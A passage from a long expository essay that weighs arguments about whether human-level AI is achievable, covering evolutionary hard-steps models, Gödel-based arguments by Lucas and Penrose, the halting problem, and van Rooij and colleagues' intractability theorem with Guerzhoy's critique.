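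However, all these animals inherited the same starting materials. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. The early neurons of the wormlike ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible, and that feature might itself have been a fluke. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages and look very different in flies, octopuses and people, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. These animals may also have shared some luck in the Earth's geology or its position in the Solar System, but engineers are less likely to have to reproduce that.

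We also don't know whether the abilities of these animals could grow into ours. An octopus's brain may be as specialised as a chess program, in ways that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Only our own lineage has demonstrated robustly human-level intelligence. This might mean that the final steps are very hard to evolve, or that the first species to reach this level prevents others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user, so most civilisations may have no equals around them even if their kind of intelligence evolves easily.

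Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open, since we cannot tell from the animal evidence which is correct. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the wormlike ancestor. It may require a very unlikely step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been a rare design that happened to extend well.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

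In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from when humans appeared. Nobody can calculate how long evolution typically needs to produce a technological civilisation. It could be a million years or many times the age of the universe. How long a planet stays habitable depends on its star, and Carter saw no reason why that should be close to the time evolution needs. So evolution probably needs either much less time than a planet like Earth offers or much more.

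If evolution usually produced intelligent life in much less time than a planet stays habitable, civilisations would usually appear early. We appeared late, since the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. That leaves the possibility that evolution usually needs much more time than it gets. Intelligent life would then fail to evolve in time on almost every planet, and Earth would be one of the few exceptions. Carter inferred that intelligent life is rare even on suitable planets.

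Shulman argues that if intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, that would have been excellent evidence that it is easy to evolve. It actually took about four-fifths of the period, so we have to count that as evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

Carter's conclusion depends on his assumption that the time evolution takes to produce intelligence is unrelated to how long a planet stays habitable. It also depends on giving little initial probability to the middle case, in which evolution typically takes a few billion years. Someone with a biological reason to expect that timescale would not need to believe that intelligence arose here through great luck.

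### Hanson's locks and the number of hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution is slow because it must pass through one or more hard steps, each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The timing of our arrival is evidence of how many such steps there could have been, but it is very weak evidence of how hard each one was.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take on average 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Many people try, each has only one hour, and you hear only about those who open all five. In one such success, the times might be about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. You can still recognise the two easiest locks, but the other three look alike,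 although one is a hundred times harder than another. A lock that took a million years on average would look much the same in the successful attempts.

This happens because a hard lock has almost the same small chance of opening in any minute of the hour. A harder lock has a smaller chance, but that chance is still spread evenly. So among the attempts in which the lock opened, its difficulty doesn't affect when it opened.

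The same reasoning gives a formula. If the available time doubles, the chance that one hard step has happened roughly doubles, and the chance that *n* hard steps have all happened in sequence grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ. In general, the chance of finishing all *n* steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among the planets that finish within the full habitable period *T*, the share that finish by the earlier time *t* is:

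(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The difficulties of the individual steps cancel out. On Earth, evolution took about 4.5 billion years and had about 1.1 billion left, so *t* is 4.5 and *T* is 5.6. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ is a little over 0.21, in line with Hanson's figure of 21%. Only about one successful planet in five would have finished as early as ours did.

The 21% is the chance of finishing this early if there were seven hard steps, not the chance that there were seven. A 21% chance is mild evidence against seven steps. The chance of finishing this early is about 42% for four steps, 1.3% for twenty, and one in three billion for a hundred. The timing therefore counts strongly against theories in which humans evolved through a long series of extremely unlikely steps.

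The formula also gives a best guess of about four hard steps. On average, *n* hard steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left over, and a remainder of 1.1 billion years out of 5.6 billion is about one part in five. Watson (2008) also gives four. Carter at first believed that the Earth would remain habitable for much longer and allowed only one or two steps, but he later revised the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

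The most useful result for AI is that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the other six could have occurred at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years. Six million years is only about one part in 750 of that time, so the chance that any of the six occurred since the split is below 1%. Going back to the first primates, perhaps 85 million years ago, raises the chance of a second hard step to about 11%, which Shulman still considers unlikely.

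These limits depend on a simple model in which each evolutionary step is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds disasters that can undo a step, such as an extinction that removes every creature with the new ability. Steps can then occur in quick succession, because a lineage that takes longer is likely to suffer a disaster before it finishes. Earlier counts may therefore be too low, and several hard steps could have occurred in the last 500 million years. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier judged this problem modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives evolution more chances to complete the remaining steps.

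### The case for no hard steps at all

Most of the people who developed Carter's model were astrophysicists, economists and futurists. Mills, Macalady and colleagues, a group that included specialists in the history of the Earth, questioned whether the model is needed. Their paper, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, final version 2025), collected the steps that earlier authors had proposed. The five most popular were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

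Biologists usually suspect that such steps are improbable because each appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. One is that evidence of further cases may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and for a long time this looked like a unique event. Then biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know it had existed.

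A successful lineage may also prevent similar ones from evolving, by taking the available resources or destroying the conditions in which it arose. Life, for example, began in an atmosphere without oxygen and later filled it with oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have shut out their rivals in a similar way. Neanderthals may have had intelligence like ours, and anthropologists still debate whether our species drove them to extinction.

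The paper also explains our late arrival without appealing to luck. The highest human settlements suggest that people cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. Open fires require about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach those levels until around 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history to date had passed. Carter found it hard to imagine what could have delayed intelligence if it was easy to evolve, and a lack of oxygen is a plausible answer.

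If we start counting 400 million years ago, when the oxygen arrived, and 1.1 billion years remain, humans appeared about 27% of the way through the period in which they could have existed. That is not suspiciously late, so Carter's reason for rejecting easy intelligence becomes much weaker. The later start also leaves less room for hard steps near the end. If two hard steps had to happen after the oxygen arrived, the chance of completing both this early would be 0.27², or about 7%. Shulman and Bostrom had made the general point that built-in delays tighten the limits on the number of hard steps.

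Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely too. If it was a fluke, intelligence still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. They propose testing their alternative by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older planets.

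Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the paper leaves an important pattern unexplained. The proposed steps are spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is similar to the time remaining. Without hard steps, he says, this could only be "a remarkable coincidence". Mills and colleagues acknowledge the pattern. The gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest gaps are only two or three times as long as the shortest.

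The pattern is weaker evidence than it appears. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps on average, but any particular set of gaps should be quite irregular. If five steps happen at random times, the longest of the four gaps between them takes up about half the total on average, and the shortest about a sixteenth. The actual gaps are more regular than that. People also chose the steps after looking at the record, and some of the dates are uncertain by hundreds of millions of years. Hanson's stronger point is that the time remaining is also about a billion years, though this is only one data point.

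Later papers take both sides. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper about the spread of civilisations through space, cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues as a reason to avoid building on Hanson's assumptions about evolution. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, really were hard. In each case, the code is useless without an interpreter, which itself depends on the code. For example, cells build the machinery that reads their genes by following instructions in those genes, so neither could develop far without the other. Earlier lists of hard steps mostly gave no reason why the steps should be hard anywhere, not just on Earth. This proposal gives one, but Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues present it as a conjecture.

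The evidence about the origin of life is better. Life started early on Earth, but this could be a selection effect, because planets where life starts late may never produce observers. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for this and still found odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in conditions like ours. The figure relies on a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. If that estimate is right, the origin of life was probably not one of the hard steps, but the later steps remain as uncertain as before.

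### From evolution's difficulties to engineers' difficulties

For engineers, which step in evolution depended on luck matters more than how much luck it took. Suppose the hard step was complex cells, which evolve on only one living planet in a billion. Civilisations would then be extremely rare, but one that did arise would have no special difficulty building a thinking machine, because computers aren't made of cells. Carter could therefore be right that intelligent life is rare without this being a reason for AI researchers to worry.

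A hard step in the evolution of brains would be a more serious obstacle. If early neurons have some rare property that lets them scale up into a human brain, designers may go a long time without finding an equivalent. They would still have an advantage over evolution, since they can dissect animal brains and copy what they find. They can also create designs that evolution never produced, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors.

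The evolutionary record is somewhat reassuring about the period after nervous systems appeared, when evolution solved the problems most like those of AI. Several lineages independently evolved sophisticated abilities, and the timing argument leaves room for few hard steps near the end. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that, for people who reason by SSA, the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

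But a limit on the number of hard steps doesn't limit how hard each one is. The evolutionary record is compatible with one hard step between chimpanzees and humans, and that step could be almost arbitrarily hard. Shulman notes that this matters for judging progress in AI. If the main difficulties lie early, in getting a brain-like system to work at all, a machine with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee might appear only shortly before one with the abilities of a person. If there is a hard step after the chimpanzee, engineers could reach that level and remain there for a very long time.

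## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The evolutionary record can make a thinking machine look easier or harder to find. A mathematical proof that computers cannot match people would be more serious, because it would rule out a computer with human rationality even in principle. Some philosophers believe that Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 provides the basis for such a proof.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are statements that it takes as starting points, and rules for deriving further statements from them. His first incompleteness theorem covers every system that meets three conditions:

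1. The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
2. A machine following a fixed procedure could list everything the system proves.
3. The system includes enough arithmetic, meaning the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

For every such system, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

To find this statement, Gödel turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. He began by giving every formula a code number. In a simple code, the symbol 0 counts as 1 and the equals sign as 2, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Anyone can recover the formula from 90, because every number splits into primes in only one way. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a code number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, and Gödel showed how to express "number *x* codes a proof of formula number *y*" in the language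 of arithmetic.

He then needed a formula that refers to itself. Take the formula "No number codes a proof of what you get by putting *y* into formula number *y*", where *y* is a blank to be filled with a number. This formula has its own code number, say *g*. Putting *g* into the blank produces the statement G: "No number codes a proof of what you get by putting *g* into formula number *g*." Putting *g* into formula number *g* is how we got G, so G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

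If the system proved G, some number would code that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, which would prove the negation of G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and so G is true. It is true in an ordinary mathematical sense. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, points out that G can be written as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

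Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The system can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's four steps

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave the best-known argument from the theorem to a limit on machines. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, reasoned as follows:

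1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. What it can produce therefore corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. A machine that matched the mind would have to produce truths of arithmetic, because people can.
3. If the machine is consistent, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.

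People can therefore do at least one thing that this machine cannot. Since Lucas can repeat the argument for any proposed machine, he concludes that no machine can do everything a mind can. He accepts that engineers might imitate any particular piece of human behaviour, but not all of it at once.

Lucas is right that giving the machine G as an extra axiom does not remove the limitation. It creates a different machine, which has a new unprovable statement of its own. Even if a programmer added a rule that kept supplying such statements for ever, the enlarged system would still have one that it could not prove.

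### Turing's reply

Turing had already discussed the objection in 1950, in the paper that proposed his conversation test. He replied that critics had proved that machines have limits but had only asserted that people do not share them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has scored only a "petty triumph", since another machine might get it right.

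Lucas answered that he was trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not better, and that one difference is enough. He also did not have to defeat all machines at once, because his opponent has to name a single machine that matches the mind. This answers the remark about petty triumphs, but it does not supply the missing proof that people have no similar limits.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives his example of a similar limit on a person, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas is consistent, he cannot assert the sentence, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradiction. The parallel is inexact because G is a statement of arithmetic and Whiteley's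 sentence is self-referring English. Still, being unable to assert a truth that is obvious to others is not a sign of lower intelligence.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person must know that the system is consistent.

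This may be reasonable for a simple system, but a system that matched a human mind would be enormously complicated, and experts can struggle to tell whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. The philosopher W. V. Quine published a theory of sets called New Foundations in 1937, and Krajewski wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew whether it was consistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since produced a proof that it is and checked it by computer. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that people might be machines but be unable to find out which machines they are.

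Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a talk he first gave in 1990, argued that anyone who proposes a machine as a match for the mind should be able to vouch for its consistency. He would then ask whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence, G. If it would, the machine is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it would not, the machine must be consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, and Lucas can then assert G himself.

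The opponent may not know whether the machine is consistent, however, and logicians have proved that no mechanical procedure can identify all the consistent machines. Lucas thinks that an opponent who doesn't know has not prepared his case properly. But a machine could match the mind even if nobody could tell whether it was consistent, and an engineer could build it without knowing.

Krajewski also proves that a systematic version of Lucas's method produces inconsistent answers. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical method that answers every consistent machine with a statement the machine cannot prove. Because the method is mechanical, some machine can list all his answers. If the list were consistent, the method would have to answer this machine too, with a statement not on the list. But the list contains all his answers, so it must be inconsistent.

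Lucas can reply that his method is not mechanical. He did describe a style of arguing that an intelligent person can learn but no program fully captures. He may be right that people have this ability, but he cannot assume it in an argument meant to prove that people can do what machines can't.

The contest also involves an idealised person. Lucas admits that working out G for a machine as complicated as a mind might be beyond any human mathematician, and suggests that others could help. The philosopher David Boyer objected that a person's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do. That reply is reasonable as a point about the nature of minds, but human-level AI has to match real people, who run out of time, not a mathematician with unlimited time and assistance.

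### Reasoners that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove G. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines.

Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes that people give up when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a contradiction can stay hidden for years without doing much harm. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system that contained one, and he did not learn of it until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Some logicians have also devised systems in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

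Lucas thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, because it would follow fixed rules when making corrections. But the theorem applies only to a set of statements that is consistent and can be listed mechanically, and one of these conditions may fail if the machine sometimes outputs a false theorem and later withdraws it. All the statements it ever outputs can be listed mechanically, but they may contradict one another. The statements it never withdraws may be consistent, but there may be no mechanical way to list them, because the machine never marks a statement as final. Putnam similarly argued that the theorem does not apply to programs that can revise their conclusions about what they have proved.

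People and today's language models both reason in this fallible way, so a machine does not have to be consistent to match human rationality.

Lucas himself accepted that a sufficiently complicated machine might one day have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say that it was no longer a machine, and that people had found a way to create minds other than having children. But whether we call the result a machine does not change what people can build.

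### Penrose's version

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He rejected the idea that mathematicians unknowingly follow a procedure too complicated for them to understand, arguing that mathematics consists of simple and obvious steps. Krajewski replies that Penrose overlooks the possibility of a hidden procedure. Mathematicians can inspect the steps they write down, but not what their brains do to find them.

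Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced such a procedure, because he thought the slightest mutation would tend to make it useless. Small changes often break programs that people write by hand, but neural networks are much less fragile, and gradient descent improves them through a long series of small changes.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which he considered more original than the first and widely ignored. In outline, it runs as follows:

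1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, the system I get by adding the assumption "I am F".
3. A sound system is consistent, so I know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that statement.
5. But F′ contains all my reasoning and the assumption I used, so it should be able to prove whatever I have just proved. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

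In the new argument, the soundness of F follows from my own soundness, so I don't need to inspect a vast program to check its consistency. The argument now depends on the premise that I can know my reasoning is sound. Krajewski reports Chalmers's objection that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, even if no machine is involved.

An example shows how this can happen. Consider the statement "I can never establish this statement beyond doubt." If my reasoning is sound and I established the statement, it would be true, so I could not have established it. I therefore can't establish it. But that is what the statement claims, so I seem to have established it after all. This contradiction comes from my certainty that my own reasoning is sound, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument doesn't show that F is at fault. People may reason soundly without being able to know for certain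 that they do.

Penrose replied to worries about human error by separating ordinary mistakes, which mathematicians can correct, from truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this distinction too vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood exposed a mistake in it 11 years later. Until then, mathematicians who accepted the proof had no obvious way to tell it from an unassailable one.

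Penrose went further than Lucas and concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. He proposed that these might be quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. Critics doubt that such effects could survive in a warm brain or influence how neurons fire. If Penrose were right, digital computers could not reproduce human rationality, but other kinds of machine might.

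### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture, he drew a weaker conclusion, now known as Gödel's disjunction: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle, or both.

Suppose that a machine can list exactly those statements of arithmetic that people could ever prove. Gödel assumed that people prove only truths, so the list is consistent, and its Gödel statement is true but missing from the list. People could then never prove that statement. If no such machine exists, the mind surpasses every machine.

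Lucas asserts the first half of the disjunction, so he has to rule out the possibility that only the second half is true. Gödel rejected the second half because he was convinced that reason can solve every mathematical problem, but his theorem does not establish that. He told the logician Hao Wang in 1972 that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and even "be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. Engineers could therefore find such a machine by trial and error, and training a neural network is roughly that kind of search.

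Most mathematical logicians now reject Lucas's argument, according to Krajewski. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". In work published in 2016 and 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner tested the reasoning formally by adding a symbol for "is known" to the language of arithmetic. In a natural system of this kind, he proved Gödel's disjunction, but the strict counterparts of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments failed.

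Penrose has continued to defend his argument, and Lucas was encouraged that his critics disagree about where he went wrong. Some say people may be consistent machines without knowing it, while others say people may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski answers that people must be either consistent or inconsistent, and that Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

### The halting problem

A related limit comes from Turing's work on computation. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

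No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about Contrary.

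The proof rules out a procedure that answers every case, but it doesn't prevent a machine from answering a great many correctly and reporting that it can't answer the rest.

Nobody has shown that people can do better than computers at telling whether programs stop. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers and stop if it finds an exception. Anyone who could always tell whether programs stop would know whether Goldbach was right, yet generations of mathematicians have failed to find out. Lucas admitted that Turing's result does not make it obvious that a mind could do what a computer cannot, which is one reason he chose Gödel's theorem instead.

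Undecidability may mainly limit what people can prove about machines. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost every property of what a program computes. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that results of this kind rule out complete guarantees of security. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to traits such as being intelligent or moral, so a general test for them may still be possible. But engineers don't need a general test to build a reasoning machine, just as programmers don't need to solve the halting problem to write useful software.

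## The argument that learning human thought takes too much computation

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that a computer could build a human-like mind by machine learning in principle but not in any realistic time, and they offer a mathematical proof. This differs from the halting problem, which no machine can solve however long it runs. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought may be a form of computation, so a machine with human rationality remains possible in principle.

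### Hard problems and worst cases

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its running time grows as the problem gets bigger. A method that takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n* needs 10,000 steps when *n* is 100, which a laptop finishes in an instant. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far too many for any existing computer. A method is polynomial if the number of steps never grows faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem counts as tractable if it has a polynomial method and intractable otherwise.

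For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an answer, although checking one is easy. Suppose you are choosing guests for a party and must meet many conditions, such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". You can check a proposed guest list against the conditions one by one. Finding a list that meets all of them seems much harder, since 100 possible guests allow 2¹⁰⁰ lists.

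NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The party problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial method solves every instance of the party problem, but many instances may still be easy. For example, suppose each condition mentions only two people. If one condition is "invite Ann or Bob", leaving out Ann forces you to invite Bob, which may force another choice, and so on. A computer can follow these chains and solve the problem for thousands of guests in a moment. When a condition mentions three people, leaving out one of them still leaves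 a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her conditions are more favourable than a real engineer's. Her examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves approximately as people do.

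"Approximately" is a very low bar here. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program *A* has to do only slightly better across the situations it meets:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The number *n* is the maximum length of a situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, a success rate of 1.01% would be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Its chance of finding one can also shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the margin can.

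The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is too hard. The solver is given a size limit *k* and examples, each a string of *n* bits with a one-bit label. The solver is also guaranteed that either some efficient program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to find out which is true. Even though the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable, given standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP.

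The rest of the argument is a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a polynomial method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process often enough to make bad luck unlikely.
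4. If a perfect program exists, her method will produce one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, hers will fail the test.
5. Her method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that scaling machine learning up to real-world complexity would take astronomical resources. They say that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual use but fails rigorous tests. However much AI improves, they write, it will be "off by light-years". They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

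They have kept to this position. A 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, says the field of AI has a history of mistaking its products for theories of cognition, "or even minds themselves". Its main text presents the theorem as an established result and does not discuss the criticism that had appeared by then.

### Two meanings of one letter

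That criticism came from Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-like AI. He objects that the proof uses the letter *D* for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs. In the reduction, *D* is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time.

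The reduction works only with the second meaning. In step 2, Ingenia's method receives examples from the puzzle, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on these examples. If it does, it doesn't solve the puzzle, and there is no contradiction.

The proof therefore shows that no polynomial-time method can learn every distribution that an efficient program can generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. Concluding that human thought in particular takes too much computation to learn is the same mistake as calling a particular party list hopeless because the party problem is NP-hard, without checking whether each condition on the list involves only two people, which would make it quick to solve.

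To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same if you replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout, so the proof would equally show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. But a neural network did so in 2012. A defender might answer that the theorem is about growth, while ImageNet is a fixed collection. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection, because the proof would also show that no machine can learn to separate dark images from bright ones, which is easy for pictures of any size.

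The idealised conditions were supposed to make Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so that if she fails, real engineers must fail too. Perfect data does make her problem easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that her problem is easier than the real one overall.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is as hard to learn as the puzzle. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including encryption methods designed so that nobody can work backwards from the results. Guerzhoy replies that this makes learning impossible only if we hide the relevant information. Neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but if the examples include the key and the intermediate steps, a machine may be able to learn the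 procedure. He also notes that many algorithms people carry out already exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. Without it, a mathematician can't show that human behaviour has whatever property makes a distribution hard to learn.

The theorem's low bar creates another difficulty, this time for how van Rooij and colleagues explain the apparent success of current systems. They say that these systems make errors in exponentially many situations. Such errors would show that a system falls short of people, but the theorem is about systems that barely beat chance. A string of random letters almost never makes a sensible reply to a question, whereas a modern chatbot's replies usually make sense, even when they are false. Strictly, success at one input size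 cannot refute a theorem about growth with input size, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that trivially simple situations may be manageable. But users often give chatbots thousands of words at a time, which is hard to describe as trivially simple.

An online list, *10 quick takes about AGI*, makes a much broader claim: that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, because its results mainly concern fully general methods and how they behave as problems grow arbitrarily large. That goes too far, since banks rely on encryption because typical instances of certain problems seem to be hard for everybody. Complexity theory can support practical limits, but only when there is proof, or good reason to believe, that the actual instances of a problem are hard.

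Guerzhoy accepts that human behaviour may be intractable to learn, and he agrees with his opponents that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) later added an argument from physics and evolution. He points out that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures who use language. If P ≠ NP would make producing such creatures intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event, so sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be assuming what they need to prove.

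This reply is weaker than his first. Evolution did not have to copy anyone's behaviour from examples, so producing people could have been tractable even if learning to imitate them is not. And if an unlikely event happened, the observation selection effect would explain why we find ourselves on the planet where it happened. Guerzhoy mentions this possibility himself.

### What a learner gains from structure

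The dispute depends on how much structure human behaviour has. A small example shows why structure matters. Someone learning to recognise edible mushrooms might use the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mushroom has a ring or white gills. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers.

Let *H* be the set of rules that the learner is willing to consider, and suppose that the true rule is among them. The learner sees some random examples and picks any rule that fits them all. We want the chosen rule to be wrong about at most a fraction ε of future mushrooms. A rule that is worse than this gets a single random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). To keep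 that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

*m* = (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so that the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 90% of the time.

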